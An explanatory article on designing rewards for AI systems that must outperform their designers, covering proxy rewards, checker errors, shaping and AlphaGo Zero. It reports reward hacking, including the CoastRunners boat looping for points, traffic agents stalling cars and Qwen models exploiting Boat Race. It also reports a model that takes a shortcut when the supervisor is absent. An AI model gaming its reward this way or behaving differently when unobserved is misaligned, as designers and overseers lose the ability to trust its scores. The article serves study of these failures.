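# Reward design for AI systems that must exceed their designers' own ability at a task

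## Training a system to do what its designers cannot

Reward design means deciding what counts as success at a task and expressing it as a number that training can use. Much of machine learning does not need it, because the people who build a system can also do its task. They label photographs, drive a car while a computer records the steering, or write good answers to questions, and the system learns to reproduce what they did. But people also build systems for tasks they cannot do themselves, such as playing a board game better than any champion or finding a proof that no mathematician has found. For these tasks, there are no examples at the level the builders want, so the training signal has to come from another source.

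Training pushes a system toward whatever earns a high reward. If the reward only roughly matches what the designers intended, the system can score well and still do the wrong thing. The designers may have trouble noticing, because they could not have done the task either.

### Policies, rewards and updates

The *policy* is the system in training, seen as a rule that turns a situation into an action or an answer. For a chess program, the situation is a position and the action is a move. The *reward* is the number the policy is trained to maximize. The *grader* is the program, person or model that assigns the reward. The *designer* is the person or team that specifies the reward.

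Reinforcement learning uses such a number to train a policy by trial and error. The policy takes an action, the grader scores it, and a training program changes the policy so that well-scored behavior becomes more common. Nobody supplies the right action. The reward may also come late. A chess program might get a single number at the end of a game, and training then has to divide the credit among forty moves.

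*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the goal as choosing a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. "Expected" here means averaged over the situations the policy meets and over the chance element in its own choices. For a language model that answers one question at a time, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the quantity to maximize as

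J = E[ R(q, a) ]

where q is a question from the training set, a is an answer that the policy produces for it, R is the reward for that answer and E stands for the average. A policy that solves 10% of its problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, has an expected reward of 0.1.

Training raises J in small steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in a policy gradient, a standard kind of update, the training program computes which of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) contributed to an action and whether to make that action more or less likely. In one popular version, group relative policy optimization, the model answers the same question several times, say eight, and the grader scores each answer. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's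 standard deviation to get each answer's "advantage". If two of the eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

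This procedure doesn't depend on how a person would answer, so human skill doesn't limit it. It does need some correct answers to start from. If all eight answers are wrong, all eight advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, that groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common even when the grader makes no mistakes.

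### Doing, judging and measuring

A designer may be able to do a task, judge attempts at it, or measure their quality. Doing the task means performing it at the level the system should reach, which lets the designer supply *demonstrations* for the system to imitate. Judging means looking at a finished attempt and telling how good it is. Measuring means using a procedure or a real-world outcome to determine how good it is, such as by counting wins or timing a program.

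Judging work is often easier than doing it. Many people who cannot write a good joke can recognize one, and a programmer who cannot tell by reading which of two sorting routines is faster can run both and time them. But designers cannot count on judging being easier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reviews several results on this point, including a 2025 finding that stronger models make errors that are harder for a checking model to detect. It also cites a 2024 proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of correct labels an evaluation needs by at most half.

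Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, divided tasks by the training signal available for them. An algorithmic signal comes from a program that can evaluate the result or generate correct examples. A human signal comes from a person who demonstrates the task or judges attempts at it. Tasks "beyond human" scale are those that a single person can neither perform nor take in well enough to judge. They gave an example of each for supervised learning (learning from correct answers) and for reinforcement learning:

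| Training signal | What supplies it | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A program | Learning data structures | Playing games |
| Human | A person who demonstrates or judges | Classifying images | Driving "well" |
| Beyond human | Nothing that is quick enough to learn from | Long-term prediction | Designing a transit system |

The rows are not ordered by difficulty. No programmer can demonstrate Go at a superhuman level, but Go has an algorithmic signal because a short procedure decides who won. A designer who can measure a result may need neither of the other abilities. For economic policy, another example from the 2018 paper, the measurement takes years. Economic growth would eventually provide some evidence of how good a policy was, but that is too slow for a system that needs thousands of trials.

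In 2018 Christiano and colleagues knew of no way to train a system to do such tasks much better than a person, and they proposed amplification, in which a person works with the help of copies of the system. In 2026 Yang and colleagues listed several substitutes for having a person judge every attempt, such as checking answers, running code, using models trained on human judgments, measuring agreement among a model's own answers, and observing changes in an environment. They warn that the less a signal depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit.

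When designers cannot get the signal they want, they pick something measurable that tends to go along with it. What the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it, is the *true objective*. A measurable reward that stands in for it is a *proxy reward*. Christiano and colleagues give the example of users' reported satisfaction, which is easy to collect, as a proxy for long-term benefit to society, which is hard to measure. The two may agree well enough as long as nobody optimizes for either, but a system that maximizes reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

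*Reward hacking* is getting a high proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. Researchers have also defined it formally by comparing how the proxy and the true objective rank policies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classes it among the problems that come from having the wrong objective function, where the training algorithm works as intended but the designer gave it a faulty reward.

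### Where imitation stops

Demonstrations spare the designer from choosing a number at all. Their weakness is that a system that copies its teachers perfectly does the task as they do it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose that k experts produce the training data, and that each example comes from one of them at random. Given unlimited data, the best imitator reproduces the average of their habits. It gives answer y to question x with probability

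f(y | x) = (1/k) × [ f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x) ]

where each term in the brackets is one expert's probability of giving that answer. The expected reward of this mixture is the average of the experts' expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. At least one expert therefore does as well as the imitator or better.

The proof covers only an imitator that answers with the same frequencies as its teachers, and one that answers with different frequencies can outperform them. A language model produces probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses from them. At temperature 1 the model picks each option as often as it has learned that people pick it. Near temperature 0 it always picks the most popular option. Suppose that in some chess position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six poor moves, each 10%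 of the time. An imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near temperature 0 it finds the best move every time, because players choose each poor move less often than the best one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a free chess server. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next character in game records, using only games by players below a chosen rating. They did not give the models the rules, the board or the ratings. Near temperature 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average across all positions, which fits the idea that a weak player plays sensibly until one bad blunder.

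A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. The players in its training games chose less varied moves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. This hypothesis is consistent with the arithmetic of voting, since a mistake that most players make wins the vote. They also state that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

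In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this averaging denoising and examine it alongside two other ways an imitator can beat its sources, selection and generalization. They trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about a world of invented facts. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts but wrong in different ways, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Selection works when people write mostly about what they know, so that a model learns law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers. In generalization, the model combines facts from different experts, such as one who knows who wrote a book and another who knows where that writer was born. All three need varied teachers who together already hold the necessary knowledge, so they offer much less for a task at which every available teacher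 is weak in the same way.

Another way past the limit is to combine imitation with a reward. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that trains a system to copy demonstrations and also rewards it for exploring what is unfamiliar. The system can outperform its demonstrators, but this depends partly on whether novelty and success go together in the task. The designer is therefore still using a proxy for success that may not fit the task.

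### The reward engineering problem

In May 2016 Paul Christiano asked how to reward a system so that it behaves well in open-ended settings, where there is no simple goal such as winning a game. Following Daniel Dewey, he called this the reward engineering problem. In his version, an evaluation process turns the record of what the system did into a reward between 0 and 1, and training maximizes that reward. The process can consult, any number of times, a judge who is smarter than the system and makes good decisions. The problem is to design the process so that the system earns the most reward by making good decisions itself.

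Christiano knew of three basic approaches. In direct supervision, the judge scores what the system did or compares two attempts. In imitation, the judge does the task, and the system earns reward for producing records that look like the judge's. In inverse reinforcement learning, the judge also does the task, but a program infers what reward the judge seems to be maximizing, and the system trains on that reward.

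Imitation can fail when the demonstrator is more skilled than the system. Christiano imagines a judge who stacks blocks quickly and whose tower falls 1% of the time. The system is clumsier, and its tower always falls when it stacks quickly. It should stack slowly, but the judge never does, so it has no example to copy. It may even learn to stack quickly and fail, since the judge's demonstrations include some fallen towers.

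Inferring a reward from a judge's behavior is difficult for a related reason. A judge who always builds a perfect tower never shows which imperfections matter more. If the system can build a tall tower or a stable one but not both, the judge's behavior doesn't show which it should build. Once inferred, the reward is also used to grade the system's attempts, just as a judge's scores would be, so it has all the problems of direct supervision.

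Direct supervision requires a judge who knows more than the system about whether a particular action is good, and a judge who is smarter in general may not. In Christiano's counterexample, someone asks the system for an original picture, and it copies an existing one with some changes. The system had to look at only one picture to make the copy, but the judge would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. Greater intelligence would help little, because the judge lacks a fact about how the picture was made that was present in the system's own computation.

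Christiano considered letting the judge see how the system arrived at its action. This is simple if a log shows which painting the system looked at. It is much harder if the system absorbed the painting into its parameters during training, because the system then doesn't look at the painting while it works, so a log can't record it. The designer could also train the system to explain its work, but this conflicts with training it to score well, because an honest explanation will sometimes lower the score.

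All of these difficulties arise even when the judge is smarter than the system. In the cases that follow, the judge is no longer smarter. A designer who cannot match the system may not notice that a picture is a copy, and may also lack the skill to see what is wrong with an original one.

### A checker that fails as problems get harder

One response is to replace judgment with a *checker*, a grader that decides success by a fixed procedure, such as comparing an answer with a key or running a program against a set of tests. A checker works without insight into the task, but the designer's own limits still matter, because a checker that makes even a few mistakes becomes less useful as the problems get harder.

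When a policy solves fewer of its problems, a smaller share of the answers its checker accepts are right, even if the checker stays the same. For example, a checker might accept every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy solves 10% of its problems, 10,000 attempts produce 1,000 right answers, which the checker accepts, and 9,000 wrong ones, of which it accepts 450. About 69% of the 1,450 accepted answers are right. If the same policy gets harder problems and solves only 0.1% of them, 10,000 attempts produce 10 right answers, and the checker accepts those along with about 500 wrong ones. Only about 2% of the accepted answers are then right.

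For a solve rate p and a rate f of accepting wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, most of the answers it accepts will be wrong once fewer than about 4.8% of the system's answers are right. To bring the share of accepted answers that are right back to 69% on the harder problems, the designer would need a checker that accepts about one wrong answer in 2,200 instead of one in 20.

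The checker's mistakes affect the policy through the group update described earlier. In eight attempts at one of the harder problems, the chance that any is right is under 1%. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong answer is about one in three. When it accepts exactly one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, whether or not it is right.

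Real checkers show the same pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs for two sets of simple programming tasks, accepted the programs that passed the basic tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on those programs. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts, because models solve the easy tasks early and the later attempts go to the hard ones. Trying again does not help because it does not lower the chance that a wrong program passes the basic tests.

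Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the reasoning behind math answers that an automatic check had marked correct. For one strong model, they compared three benchmarks and found that the share of these answers that rested on flawed reasoning was larger on the harder benchmarks. Since the final answers matched the key, the check was mistaken only if the designer wanted valid reasoning and not just the correct answer.

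How much damage such errors do in training depends on whether they are random. If the checker accepted wrong answers at random, each would earn 0.05 on average and a right one 1, so over enough attempts the updates would still favor right answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning down. But a set of tests does not err at random. Zhang points out that tests that accept a wrong program accept it every time, so the error never averages out. The policy earns the same reward for that program as for a correct one, and on the harder problems above, accepted wrong answers start out fifty times as common as right ones.

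The harm from a faulty checker varies widely. Zhang trained small programming models for 400 steps on tests that let wrong programs through, and they did about as well on fresh problems as models trained on stricter tests. But Gupta and Joshi report an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. They attribute the difference to whether the model being trained can find what triggers the error and reproduce it.

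Checkers can also have error rates above 5%. Those that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules do better, and err mostly by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. But one language model used as a checker on a standard set of mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, according to the same survey. The error rate may also change as the policy improves. In another study in the survey, a checker without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 17% of those from a strong one.

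## A boat-racing game with a hand-written score

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, and most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. In 2016 researchers at the AI company OpenAI used this score as the reward for a system that learned to play the game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and had put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

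The assumption is reasonable for human players, since someone who wants to win steers along the course and hits the targets on the way. The trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

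*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. Either the reward itself is flawed, or the reward is reasonable and the agent exploits a bug or gap in the environment. CoastRunners is an example of a flawed reward, because the game worked as its makers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives another example. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead.

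Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could imitate human players, learn from people's ratings of its play, or infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. Imitation would have kept the boat on the course but limited it to human racing skill. They warned that a reward inferred from other games could be wrong too. If driving off the road carries only a small penalty in those games, an agent might conclude that it never matters much.

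### When a proxy can be hacked

A designer might hope to write a proxy reward that leaves some things out and is still safe to maximize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They assume that some "true reward" captures the true objective. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

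J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy under consideration to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores better than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot commits to a fixed set of rooms. Small changes in what the owner wants can make a safe proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom,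 worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone, which the owner values more.

However, Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial or both rank every policy in the same order. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same expected total, so it provides nothing to learn from. If a proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, it simplifies nothing, since the designer must already have settled every trade-off correctly.

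A choice among three actions shows why. Suppose a boat can win (worth 10 to the designer), finish safely without winning (worth 6) or sink (worth 0), and the proxy gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. If the boat must always take the same action, the two rewards are unhackable. If it can randomize, they are hackable, because switching from always finishing safely to winning 30% of the time and sinking 70% of the time raises the expected proxy reward from 0 to 0.3 but lowers the expected true reward from 6 to 3.

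With only two actions, a policy can vary only the probability of choosing the first, so two non-trivial rewards either always rise together or always move in opposite directions. A third action adds trade-offs, such as how much more risk of sinking to accept for a higher chance of winning. If the two rewards differ on any trade-off, some change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. This can happen even among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

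The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. In the boat example, training to completion would reach the policy that always wins, which is best under both rewards. Hackability is therefore a measure of whether hacking is possible, not how likely it is. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines hacking relative to a reference set of behavior and proposes optimizing the proxy while staying close to that behavior. For CoastRunners the reference could be human play, which would keep the boat out of the lagoon but also discourage it from racing in ways no person has tried.

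### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how often a flawed proxy does harm in practice. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the simulation.

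| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
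| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars merging onto a highway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with networks beyond a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, but average commute time also rose because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

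In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, the only two things the proxy measured. But the early restrictions came when there was little sign of infection, and the true reward included a political penalty for that.

The insulin result is more debatable. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, which cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. The true reward was the patient's total cost, so the result counts as a failure. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment.

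Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In the traffic task, finer control over the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, a problem that had not appeared with larger networks.

Pan and colleagues built the flaws in on purpose, so five failures out of nine proxies can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. The more useful finding is that a designer would have had little warning. In most of the cases they examined, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even for agents that hacked the proxy. They also tested detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted one, usually a small or medium-sized network. Each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least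 one of five tasks.

A designer can check a proxy only against behavior that exists, such as human play or an early version of the agent. The CoastRunners score would have passed such a check, since people who race well also hit targets. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the reward, where a weaker one would find a solution closer to what the designer intended. For an ordinary task, the designer could use a weaker agent, but that isn't an option when the agent has to outperform everyone who might check it. Comparing the agent with a trusted one also helps less, because a better strategy looks unfamiliar, as an exploit does.

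### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The obvious fix for CoastRunners is to reward finishing the race, but an untrained boat may never finish, and then it gets no reward to learn from. Designers often deal with this by adding smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that went wrong.

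The same thing had happened to a simulated bicycle in 1998. Its designers rewarded it for riding toward a goal and did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Four positions lie in a row before a goal worth 100 points, and each move between them loses 1 point. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each trip there and back earns 1. An agent with unlimited time can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

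Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give hints without this side effect. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which estimates how promising it is. The hint for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that reduces rewards for each step of delay. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward adds a hint of 3 and a move back subtracts 3, so a trip there and back reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added hints.

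Over two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle situation cancels, and over any number of steps only the potentials of the first and last situations remain. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, the hints add up to −Φ(s₀). This number doesn't depend on the route, so the hints change every policy's total by the same amount and don't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

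This is useful for a system that must outperform its designers, since a mistaken hint may slow learning but does not change which policy is best. The agent may still fail to find that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested agents that could see only a small area around them and had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a wall or in a strip of lava. When the hint was a plain bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, none of 20 runs learned either task. When the researchers turned the same distance into a potential, the agents reached the goal on the wall task in 97% of final tests.

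On the lava task, the straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and it raised the share of attempts that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps from 23% without hints to 53%. The potential was negative until an attempt ended, when it became zero whether the agent had reached the goal or fallen into lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned a hint of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The hints over a whole attempt add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so avoiding lava remained the best policy, but the agents had to learn this.

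A potential based on the shortest path through the gap worked better, and the agents reached the goal in 93% of final tests on the lava task. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar needed a map of the grid to calculate it. When the agents had a narrower view, they learned the wall task in all ten runs without hints but in only seven of ten runs with this potential. The researchers could not identify the cause.

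Potential-based shaping also depends on the reward it is added to. In CoastRunners the points were the only reward. If OpenAI had converted them into potential-based hints and added nothing else, every policy would have had the same total, making the reward trivial in Skalse and colleagues' sense. OpenAI would still have needed a reward for racing well. And for a task that nobody can do, the designer may not know which situations are promising.

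### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another repair is to assume that the designer will leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account the environment for which the designer wrote it.

In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. After she deploys the robot, it encounters lava, which she never considered. If her reward puts no penalty on lava, a robot that optimizes the reward literally will drive through it.

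Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they have in mind. As a formula,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average true reward of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β reflects how skilled the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work backward from the written reward to the probable true ones.

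Suppose the robot considers three possible true rewards. All three value dirt, grass and the target as Alice does, but they assign −100, 0 and +100 to lava. The training map has no lava, so V is the same for all three, and Alice's written reward gives the robot no evidence about how she values lava. The robot then chooses the route with the best worst-case reward across the three, which goes around the lava.

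In simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, robots that reasoned this way avoided it far more often than robots that took the reward literally. In a second test, closer to CoastRunners, two sensors' readings matched during training but conflicted on some new squares, much as points and winning go together until an agent finds a loophole. The robot headed for a target that both sensors identified. The method still helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when Alice's reward relied on a program that sorted terrain into the three types she knew, because the program could misclassify lava as a target.

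Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. That is a serious drawback for a system meant to find what its designers missed. The researchers suggest that the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar cases, but this would work only if the designer could judge them. The method also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features and that designers made simple, unsystematic errors. It required the robot to solve a full planning problem as part of its reasoning.

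### The boat race with language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) returned to the problem using the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. Some of the puzzles have both an *observed* reward, which is a proxy, and a *hidden* reward, which measures the true objective. In Boat Race, an agent earns observed reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track.

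The researchers first gave the puzzles to four language models without training them on the task. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not mention goals or rewards. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back off, and averaged a hidden reward of 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed laps and averaged 48.4.

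GPT-5-mini's behavior, which Çağatan and Zhao call an exploit, may have been confusion. The model had no information about what earned reward, and it averaged only 9.4 in observed reward, compared with 24.1 for the model that completed laps. In a related case, a version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning improved from −9.1 to 22.0 in hidden reward when instructed to complete laps.

The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao used group relative policy optimization to train four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four averaged between −23 and −29 in hidden reward on Boat Race. After training, the two larger models earned about 22 in observed reward by moving back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Their hidden reward rose to about 0.

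In CoastRunners, the loop scored higher than racing. In Boat Race, the untrained Qwen model got slightly more observed reward from completing laps than the trained models got from the loop. The trained models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap, so the group update had no lap to reinforce.

A second puzzle, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut that lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present but always lowers the hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward, though Çağatan and Zhao ran out of budget before its training had settled. The shortcut does earn more observed reward here when the supervisor is absent, so a model that explored more thoroughly would still have an incentive to take it.

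Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to the training on some or all of the puzzles:

- Giving credit for individual steps as well as whole attempts made no difference.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help it break the pattern.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the models incoherent.

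None of these changes altered the reward. In two other puzzles, the observed reward is also the measure of success, but training still did not always succeed. In Island Navigation, most of the models learned to walk into the water, because this ended the attempt and avoided the penalty for each further step. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal instead. Training worked best in Distributional Shift, where an agent must get past lava whose position can change. Models of all four sizes started below −50 and succeeded after training. Their test results closely followed their training results.

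## Go learned from wins and losses alone

The points in CoastRunners stood in for winning the race, but in the board game Go, a designer can reward winning itself. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go with the result of each game as its only reward. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had first learned to predict human experts' moves, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started with random moves and improved through *self-play*, in which a program plays both sides and learns from the games.

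### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes a position s and produces two outputs, p and v. The output p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program does not simply play the network's favorite move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations and records how they turn out. Each search consists of 1,600 simulations that start from the current position. At every step, a simulation takes the move a with the highest

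Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of simulations that have taken it. Q is larger for moves that have worked out well so far, and U is larger for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move that led there.

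After about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the number of times the search took each move into new probabilities, π. These usually favor stronger moves than p does, because the search looks ahead. The program picks a move from π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. Every position in the game then gets a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

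Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. For each move, the program multiplies the search's probability by the logarithm of the network's, then adds up the products and reverses the sign. If the search gives three moves 70%, 20% and 10% and the network gives them 30%, 50% and 20%, the term is about 1.14. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if the network matched the search. The third term, 0.0001 times the sum of the network's squared parameters, discourages the network from fitting the training games too closely.

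The reward z appears only in the first term, so a win affects the network's move probabilities indirectly, whereas in the group update described earlier it would directly make the winner's moves more likely. The win changes v, which guides later searches, and the network then learns to imitate those searches. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns partly from demonstrations, but they come from searches that use the same network to look ahead. Once the network matches the search, a new search using the improved network is stronger again, so imitation does not set a fixed limit.

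The value estimate also guides the program through a long game, as a designer's hints would, but AlphaGo Zero learned it from the results.

To save computing time, the program resigned games that looked lost. This risked recording losses in games it could have won. Silver and colleagues made it play 10% of games to the end and used the results to keep the share of mistaken resignations below 5%.

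### Stronger play, fewer human moves

The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat a later version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had hand-designed inputs, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human data.

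For a more direct comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of moves correctly, against 49.0% for the network from the three-day self-play run. But the self-play program played better and beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of the professional games with less error. If DeepMind had measured progress by agreement with experts' moves, it would have picked the weaker program. However, the human-trained network learned from amateur games, so the comparison does not show how well a network trained only on the best players' games would do.

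AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of corner moves and later replaced some with previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although human beginners learn them early.

Much of its strength came from search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The program trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

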